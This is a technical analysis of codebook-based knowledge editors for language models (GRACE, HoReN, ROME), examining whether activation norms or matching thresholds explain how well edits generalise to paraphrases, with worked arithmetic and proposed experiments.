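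Attention copies information between tokens, so real tokens are not independent. If the deviations of any two tokens in a prompt have a correlation of 0.1, averaging removes less of them: the norm falls from 7.5 at 4 tokens to 6.6 at 64, and the cosine between paraphrases rises from 0.63 to 0.83. Longer prompts may also contain text unrelated to the fact. If half of the averaged tokens in each of two prompts lack the fact's part, its length in each average halves, and its contribution to the prompts' inner product falls from 9 to 2.25.

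Fang and colleagues varied the pooling ratio and found that averaging few tokens missed paraphrases, while averaging most of the prompt let unrelated prompts match. These results fit the model. Fang and colleagues instead attribute the false matches to openings that many prompts share, and both explanations could be right.

None of this applies to an editor that reads a single token, because n is then always 1. Prompt length can still change that token's activation, but only through the token's position and what attention brings in from the preceding text.

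### How much norms vary in the residual stream

Aparin and Gaintseva measured the norm of the residual stream on text from ten sources, including web pages, news, scientific papers, code and questions. They report the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The table gives this coefficient three-quarters of the way through each model, averaged over the ten sources.

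| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |

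In the Llama and Qwen models, the norm at the last token hardly depends on the prompt. By the distance identity, if two vectors differ in norm by 8%, an angle of only about 4 degrees between them adds as much to their squared distance as the difference in norm. Fang and colleagues' threshold for Llama 3.1, a cosine of 0.85, allows angles of up to 32 degrees. If MLP activations at the last token behaved like the residual stream, the norm would contribute little to most comparisons in these models. For Gemma's 53%, the two contributions are equal at an angle of about 25 degrees, so the norm could matter much more.

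The variation differs somewhat between kinds of text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was between 5% and 6% on the three sets of questions and between 10% and 13% on stories, web pages and news. Questions tend to end in the same punctuation mark, while an excerpt from an article can end anywhere, so the last token may explain part of the gap. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of length, because Aparin and Gaintseva calculated the variation within each source, and a consistent difference between short questions and long articles would not appear in them.

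Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's large variation to its additional normalisation. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output as well as its input. Doubling k doubles the output of the down-projection, but the next normalisation step removes the doubling. The norm of k therefore cannot control how strongly the MLP writes to the residual stream, unlike in Llama or GPT-2.

### The first token

The figures for all prompt tokens are so much larger mainly because they include the first token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that the first position in Llama-3.2-3B has a norm of about 593 in the middle layers, roughly 14 times the typical norm at later positions. One such token is enough to produce as much variation as the table shows. If a 64-token prompt has a first token of norm 14 and 63 others of norm 1, the mean norm is 1.20, the standard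 deviation is 1.61 and the coefficient of variation is 134%.

This extra norm comes from massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues found that one or two early blocks write these extreme values, which persist because the middle blocks add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same entries. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama-3.2-3B, the norm at the first position rises from 1.1 at the embedding to 594 by layer 5, and is still between 593 and 595 at layer 20.

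The first token's resulting vector contains almost no information about the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, its norm was identical across eight prompts, but it had to be, because the first token is always the same start marker and cannot attend to later text. Qwen3-4B is a better test because it has no start marker, so its first token is an ordinary word. Shi and colleagues found that this token's norm and direction were still nearly the same for inputs from different tasks once the massive activation had formed.

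Training seems to determine which coordinates are largest and how large they get. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds had none of their three largest coordinates in common. In a smaller model, the largest coordinates were the same for ten unrelated passages, and the peak size scaled roughly with the inverse square root of the weight-decay coefficient, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. Halving that coefficient would raise the peak by about 40%.

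So the largest norms in the stream have almost nothing to do with a prompt's subject, which supports the view that norm is a poor guide to it. But the direction at these tokens is just as uninformative, and unit-normalising a key does not help if the first token dominates it. Suppose an editor makes its key by averaging the residual stream over ten tokens. The first token's vector has norm 14 and the same direction in every prompt. The other nine vectors have norm 1 and are orthogonal to the first, to one another and to the nine from any other prompt. Two unrelated prompts would then have a cosine similarity of 196/205, or 0.96. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the last 60% of a prompt, which leaves out the first token, and compare vectors computed after normalisation.

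### Spikes inside gated blocks

A large residual stream does not imply a large MLP activation, as Yang, Kim and Kim (2024) show in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*. They study quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory and time but works badly when a few values are far larger than the others. They ran 512 text samples through a range of models and recorded the largest entry of the vector entering each weight matrix. The residual stream had very large values in models with and without gated blocks, but k, the input to the down-projection, had extreme values only in the gated models.

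These spikes occurred in early and late layers and at only a few tokens, such as the start marker, a newline or an apostrophe. Only the first occurrence of the token had a spike. Yang, Kim and Kim use this to prevent spikes in the input. For Llama-2-7B, they put the start marker, the word "all" and a full stop before the input, so that the spike occurs at that full stop instead. The same punctuation mark can therefore have an extreme or an ordinary activation, depending on whether the same mark appeared earlier.

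This is the most direct evidence that surface form affects the norm of an MLP activation. The norm is at least as large as the largest entry, so a big enough spike at a full stop or newline gives k a large norm whatever the text is about. But this evidence covers only rare extremes, so it doesn't show how much the norm varies among ordinary words.

It is also unclear how often a codebook editor would encounter a spike. Fang and colleagues edit layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, whose 32 layers are numbered from zero. Sun and colleagues report that in the closely related Llama 3 8B, the block that cancels the massive activations is in the last layer. If the late spikes occur only there, layer 29 would have none. Where spikes do occur, a single one in the averaged part of a prompt could dominate the key, and normalising the average would not remove it. Normalising each token's activation before averaging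 would limit the spike's influence.

### When the subject is the first token

In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) investigated why a single ROME edit sometimes ruined a model. The worst edits to GPT-2-XL raised its perplexity from 69 to about 26,000. In nearly all the damaging cases, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt.

The immediate cause was an inconsistency in ROME's code. The formula divides by kᵀC⁻¹k, where k should be the same key throughout, but the code used a key averaged over random prefixes in one place and the key of the bare prompt in the other. For most edits the two keys were similar, and the denominator in GPT-2-XL averaged 9.60. For the damaging edits it averaged 0.04, which would make an update about 240 times too large.

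Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse, but the edits then succeeded in only 5% of these cases, because the test prompts began with the subject. Under ROME's formula, if the averaged key's product with itself is about 9.60, as for other edits, a prompt with nothing before the subject receives only 0.04/9.60, or 0.4%, of the intended change. Adding a random prefix to the test prompts raised the success rate to 100%, although generalisation to paraphrases was still only 17%. The subject was the same word throughout, but putting text in front of it changed its activation enough to determine whether the edit worked.

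A paraphrase can easily move the subject to the start of the prompt, as when "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" becomes "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". In GPT-2-XL, the second prompt would produce one of these abnormal keys if the tokeniser keeps the name as one token. Llama and Mistral models normally avoid the problem because their tokenisers put a start marker before the prompt. When Yang, Sun and colleagues removed the marker, ROME damaged those models too.

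First-token activations in GPT-2-XL are also tightly clustered. At the edited layer, their average distance from their common centre was 0.578, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. The difference appeared only after layer 8. GPT-J showed the same pattern, but Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral did not. This measurement does not separate norm from direction, since vectors can cluster tightly because they are all short or because they all point the same way. The small denominator is ambiguous in the same way, since the bare key could be short or could be nearly perpendicular to the averaged key after whitening.

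The position embedding explains only part of the effect. Giving the first token the position embedding of the second lowered the average perplexity after the damaging edits from 19,878 to 1,398 in GPT-2-XL, but it barely helped in GPT-J. Yang, Sun and colleagues suspect the main cause is that the first token cannot attend to any other token. First tokens looked normal in the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to every other.

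### Averaging over random prefixes

ROME's use of random prefixes is a way of dealing with the effect of context. For a subject S and N random pieces of text p₁ to p_N, the key is

k̄ = (1/N) Σ k(pᵢ + S)

where k(pᵢ + S) is the MLP activation at the subject's last token when pᵢ comes first. The average is over versions of the same token in different contexts, not over the tokens of one prompt, but the same arithmetic applies. Whatever the versions share remains, and whatever depends on the prefix tends to cancel.

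The pooling model illustrates how much averaging over contexts could help. Suppose the subject's own part of the activation, μ, has norm 6, and each context adds an independent deviation of norm 8. For simplicity, suppose also that C in ROME's formula is proportional to the identity matrix. If ROME stored a single activation, the subject in a new context would receive 36/(36 + 64), or 36%, of the intended change. If it stored an average of 50 activations, the subject would receive 36/(36 + 64/50), or about 97%.

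The averaged key is also shorter, with a norm of 6.1 compared with 10 for a single activation. This does no harm in ROME, whose formula divides by the averaged key's product with itself. It would matter to an editor that used Euclidean distance, because any single query would be 3.9 longer than the key. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, but averaging still raises the cosine between a stored key and the subject in a new context, from 0.36 with a single activation to 0.59 with an average of 50. Normalising a single activation would leave the cosine at 0.36, because the context has changed the activation's direction too.

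*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) describes how ROME and its successors also average the training loss over random prefixes when choosing the new output. These prefixes vary the text before the prompt without rewording the question, so they cannot show how an activation changes between paraphrases.

### The missing measurement

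No published study appears to have regressed the norm of MLP activations on prompt length, or compared it across paraphrases of the same fact. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest. It trains regression models on single units of an attention layer's output in Llama-2-13B-Chat to study how the model represents the length of the text it generates.

The experiment would take little compute. It could record the norm of k, at the layer an editor uses, for several paraphrases of each of a few thousand facts, then divide the variance into a part between facts and a part between paraphrases of the same fact. If the norm mainly reflects wording, two paraphrases of a fact should differ in norm almost as much as two unrelated prompts do. Recording both the last token and the average over the last 60% of tokens would separate the effect of pooling from the other effects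 of length, and adding neutral text before each prompt would vary length without changing the question. The same recordings would show how much the direction of k changes in each case, which matters because, according to both the algebra and the pooling model, wording and length should alter the direction as well as the norm.

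## Whether removing the norm explains the better matching

Fang and colleagues' main evidence for their view of direction is an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They edited Llama 3.1 8B with GRACE on raw activations, with GRACE on unit-normalised activations, and with HoReN, which also moves each query slightly towards similar keys before matching it. All three methods averaged activations over the last 60% of the prompt's tokens. The table gives generalisation on zsRE.

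| Version | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRACE | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| GRACE, normalised | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| HoReN | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Reliability and locality were at least 0.99 in every run. Fang and colleagues conclude that the norm had kept paraphrases from matching their keys. That follows only if ignoring the norm was the only difference between the first two versions. They write that they held the matching threshold fixed, but cosines and distances between raw activations have different scales, so the same threshold can be stricter for one than for the other.

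### Putting both thresholds on one scale

Fang and colleagues ran their GRACE baseline with a starting radius of 1. HoReN's own rule for this model requires a cosine above 0.85. If a key and a query both have norm R, the distance identity turns a radius of 1 into a minimum cosine of

1 − 1/(2R²)

The table gives this cosine for several norms, along with the radius that would be as permissive as a cosine of 0.85. The norms are illustrative, because Fang and colleagues do not report any.

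| Norm of both vectors | Minimum cosine at radius 1 | Largest angle | Radius equivalent to cosine 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60° | 0.55 |
| 1.83 | 0.85 | 32° | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 11° | 2.74 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 5.7° | 5.48 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 2.9° | 10.95 |

At norm 10, GRACE accepts angles up to 5.7 degrees, while a cosine threshold of 0.85 accepts angles up to 31.8 degrees. Switching from GRACE's threshold to the cosine threshold would therefore accept many more paraphrases even if every activation had the same norm.

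Fang and colleagues do not list the threshold for each run of the ablation, so "fixed" could also mean that they kept a radius of 1 and applied it to the normalised vectors. The first row of the table covers that case. A radius of 1 would then accept angles up to 60 degrees, which is looser still. (GRACE also shrinks its radii as edits accumulate, which complicates this reading.)

The two rules are equally strict only at a norm of about 1.83. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 entries, so their root mean square would have to be about 0.015. Averaging over tokens shortens the vectors, but 0.015 still seems small. The nearest measurement is from GPT-2-XL, a different model with an ungated MLP block. Yang, Sun and colleagues found that its activations for later tokens lay 13.9 from their common centre on average, which implies a root-mean-square norm of at least 13.9. If the norms at layer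 29 of Llama 3.1 are anywhere near that, normalising loosened the threshold considerably. If they are below 1.83, normalising tightened it, and the better matching would be strong evidence for Fang and colleagues' explanation.

### How much of the distance comes from the norm

The distance identity also gives the share of the squared distance that normalising removes. If the longer vector is ρ times as long as the shorter one and their cosine is c, the share is

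(ρ − 1)² / [(ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − c)]

At a cosine of 0.85 between two vectors, an 8% difference in norm accounts for about 2% of the squared distance, a 20% difference for 10%, and a 50% difference for 36%. The norm part equals the angular part only when the longer vector is about 1.72 times as long as the shorter one.

A variation of 8% is typical of what Aparin and Gaintseva measured in the residual stream, though MLP activations could vary more. If 8% is right, a key of norm 10 might have a paraphrase of norm 10.8. With a cosine of 0.85, the two would be 5.75 apart. Removing the squared difference in norms from the squared distance would reduce the distance to 5.69. Either way, GRACE would reject the paraphrase with a radius of 1 and accept it with a radius of 6.

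Norm matters more for vectors that point in almost the same direction. At a cosine of 0.995, the same 8% difference in norm makes up 37% of the squared distance, so a tight radius can exclude a near-duplicate of the edited prompt because of its norm. Most paraphrases probably differ more in direction than that. If the normalised version of GRACE did use a cosine threshold of 0.85, its generalisation of 0.33 means that roughly two-thirds of paraphrases lay more than 31.8 degrees from their keys. Whatever its norm, a vector at that angle is at least 10 × sin 31.8°, or 5.3, from a key of norm 10, so these paraphrases would have fallen outside a radius of 1.

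One could test this by rescaling each query to the norm of the key it is compared with and leaving the radius at 1. This removes the difference in norm without changing the angle that GRACE allows. Generalisation should rise from 0.07 to somewhere near 0.33 if norm differences were the main obstacle, but barely change if the strict radius was.

### What a larger radius might achieve

Two published results for GRACE suggest that the radius matters a lot. On Llama 3 8B with 1,000 zsRE edits, Fang and colleagues report a generalisation of 0.02 and a locality of 1.00. In the MEMOIR experiments, GRACE scored 0.37 and 1.00 with the best of three radii. That generalisation is slightly above the 0.33 that Fang and colleagues obtained by normalising, although on Llama 3.1. The comparison is loose, because the experiments may differ in the edited layer and the test prompts, and the best radius could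 have been 1. Still, unnormalised Euclidean matching can evidently recognise a third of paraphrases without measurable harm to locality.

Fang and colleagues also chose HoReN's cosine threshold separately for each model, from 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.85 for Llama 3.1, but gave GRACE its default radius everywhere, although Hartvigsen and colleagues had suggested tuning the radius on outside data. GRACE's generalisation stayed between 0.01 and 0.03 on four quite different models, which Fang and colleagues take as proof that the fault lies in how the editor compares keys with queries. A radius far too small for all four models would produce the same result.

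On GPT-OSS-20B, they placed the codebook at an attention layer because the model divides its MLP blocks among many "experts", so the stored vectors were not MLP activations. HoReN's generalisation after 10,000 edits was 0.66, lower than on the other models, but GRACE's was still only 0.02. HoReN therefore kept most of its advantage at a layer where the argument about MLP activations as fact keys does not apply. A better threshold could explain this, as could a more general tendency for a vector's direction to carry content.

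Tuning has rivaled purpose-built mechanisms elsewhere in model editing. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only a few hyperparameters of a standard weight editor and outperformed MEMIT-LTI, which adds constraints designed to prevent overfitting. They argue that engineering choices can override the effect a method's designers intended. Their experiment concerns weight updates, so it only gives reason to suspect that tuning matters here too.

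### The Hopfield step

HoReN's larger gain comes from an update borrowed from modern Hopfield networks, which retrieve a stored pattern by repeatedly moving a noisy input towards the patterns it most resembles. Given a query q and stored keys kᵢ, all of norm 1, HoReN first computes a weight for each key:

pᵢ = exp(β q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β q·kⱼ)

It then normalises the weighted average of the keys to get a target t, and replaces the query with

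(1 − γ)q + γt

which it normalises again. Fang and colleagues use β = 20, γ = 0.1 and a single step. The best-matching key must then have a cosine above the threshold with the new query. They keep the number of steps low because repeating the standard, undamped update until it converges would draw every query towards the stored keys, whether or not it concerned an edited fact.

When they ran the Hopfield step without normalisation, locality collapsed.

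| Edits | Normalised | Unnormalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.99 / 0.88 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.92 / 0.08 |
| 500 | 1.00 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.79 / 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 / 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.75 / 0.07 |

(Each cell gives reliability, generalisation and locality.) Fang and colleagues explain that large norms drag unrelated queries towards the wrong keys. But if the threshold stayed at 0.85 while the inner products grew, arithmetic alone would be enough. For two vectors of norm 10, an inner product above 0.85 requires only a cosine above 0.0085, which allows angles of up to 89.5 degrees. The step itself makes matching easier still. If nearly all the weight falls on one key k, the new query's inner product with k is

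0.9 q·k + 0.1‖k‖²

If the key has norm 10, the second term is 10, so even a query at right angles to the key passes easily. Such a query passes whenever the key's norm is above about 2.9.

Dropping the normalisation also makes the weights much more extreme. Suppose two keys have cosines of 0.70 and 0.69 with the query. With unit vectors, the first gets 1.2 times the weight of the second. With vectors of norm 10, it gets almost 500 million times the weight. A fair unnormalised version would divide β by a typical squared norm and multiply the threshold by it. If Fang and colleagues made this adjustment, the collapse would be much better evidence against using the norm, but they do not describe one. The locality of 0.07 also looks like the lowest level an editor reaches when almost every query triggers an edit. Their normalised version falls to about the same level after eight or more steps.

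If nearly every query in the unnormalised run matches some key, a paraphrase gets the right answer mostly when the right key ranks first. With 1,000 keys in the codebook, the right key ranked first for about three-quarters of paraphrases, so raw inner products often pick out the correct fact. Normalised matching did better, at 0.93, and the unnormalised version also failed on some of the edited prompts themselves. A key with a large norm can have a higher inner product with the query than an exact match does, which would explain both results. The norm therefore probably causes some errors in a large codebook, though at 100 edits the unnormalised version recognised slightly more paraphrases.

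The normalised results are also puzzling. With γ = 0.1, one step can turn a query by at most 6.4 degrees, so at a threshold of 0.85 HoReN cannot accept a query that started more than about 38 degrees from its key (a cosine of 0.79). If normalised GRACE used the same threshold without the step, the rise from 0.33 to 0.93 would mean that about 60% of paraphrases started between 32 and 38 degrees from their keys. That is possible but would be a remarkable coincidence, and lowering the cosine threshold to 0.79 without the step would accept all the same queries.

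GRACE's rule for shrinking radii is another possible explanation. Unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, so with starting radii of 1, nearly every edit with a new answer would trigger a split, which sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. This is equivalent to a cosine threshold of (3 + c)/4, where c is the keys' cosine, so keys with a cosine of 0.6 would get a threshold of 0.90. The threshold would tend to tighten as the codebook filled. Generalisation did fall from 0.41 to 0.33 as edits accumulated, although competition from additional keys could have the same effect. HoReN never shrinks a region when answers conflict. If the normalised version of GRACE kept the shrinking rule, part of the gain that Fang and colleagues credit to the Hopfield step comes from dropping that rule.

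### The value of a threshold without units

Fang and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. Unlike a radius, a cosine threshold is equally strict for every key. Even if the norm accounts for little of the distance between a paraphrase and its key, normalising removes the need to know the scale of the activations, so β and γ can stay the same across models.

Within one model, normalisation helps more when the keys' norms vary more. For example, a radius of 5.5 corresponds to a cosine threshold of 0.82 for keys and queries of norm 9.2, and 0.87 for those of norm 10.8, so an editor would lose little by using one radius for both. For norms of 5 and 15, the same radius corresponds to thresholds of 0.40 and 0.93. No single radius would work well for both, so normalisation would be essential.

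A scale-free threshold still needs tuning. HoReN's threshold of 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B accepts angles of up to 57 degrees, compared with 32 degrees for Llama 3.1. Different facts within a model may also need different thresholds. Rizwan and colleagues found that the distance between an edit and its paraphrases varied from edit to edit, which is why PENME gives each key its own radius. New paraphrases also tended to lie further from the edit than the average training paraphrase, while new unrelated prompts tended to lie closer to it than the nearest unrelated prompt in training. Fang and colleagues list adaptive thresholds as future work.

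*ELDER*, a paper on another model editor, instead attributes the problem to the discrete assignment of each edit to its own set of parameters, which makes an editor fragile when the input changes slightly. The ELDER editor replaces this assignment with a continuous association between inputs and small trained modules. If this explanation is right, any hard cut-off will fail for some paraphrases, whether it applies to distances or cosines.

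### A calibrated comparison

A test could separate the effect of the norm from that of the threshold by comparing three measures on the same stored keys and queries: the raw distance ‖q − k‖, the relative distance ‖q − k‖/‖k‖, and the cosine. The test would set each measure's threshold to give the same rate of false matches, say 1%, on unrelated prompts, then record the share of held-out paraphrases that each measure matches to the right key. Four invented cases show how the measures can differ.

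| Prompt | Key norm | Query norm | Cosine | Raw distance | Relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase A | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Paraphrase B | 20 | 20 | 0.90 | 8.9 | 0.45 |
| Paraphrase C | 10 | 15 | 0.90 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated | 10 | 10 | 0.75 | 7.1 | 0.71 |

With each threshold just strict enough to reject the unrelated prompt, raw distance accepts only A. Relative distance also accepts B, because it adjusts for the key's norm. Cosine accepts all three. If cosine did no better than raw distance on real prompts, the threshold would explain the gain in Fang and colleagues' ablation. If cosine and relative distance did equally well and both beat raw distance, the problem with raw distance would be that norms vary between keys, even though each paraphrase has about the same norm as its own key. If Fang and colleagues are right, many paraphrases are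 like C, with nearly the right direction but the wrong norm, so cosine should beat both raw and relative distance.

The calibration has to use a full codebook, because every additional key is another chance for a false match. If an unrelated prompt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching each key, independently of the others, it would trigger an edit about 10% of the time with 1,000 keys and 99% of the time with 50,000. HoReN's locality on zsRE fell from 1.00 to 0.89 over 50,000 edits with the threshold unchanged.

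The unrelated prompts also need to resemble the edits. On zsRE, both versions of GRACE had a locality of 1.00 after 1,000 edits, so any harm from a looser threshold would not have shown up there. WikiBigEdit is a harder test because its unrelated prompts share subjects and relations with the edits. HoReN's locality on it after 1,000 edits was 0.65 and its generalisation 0.75, with the same threshold of 0.85. Fang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to prompts with a less regular structure, but a threshold that is too loose for closely related facts would also reduce locality. Nobody appears to have published the calibrated comparison for a codebook editor on either dataset.
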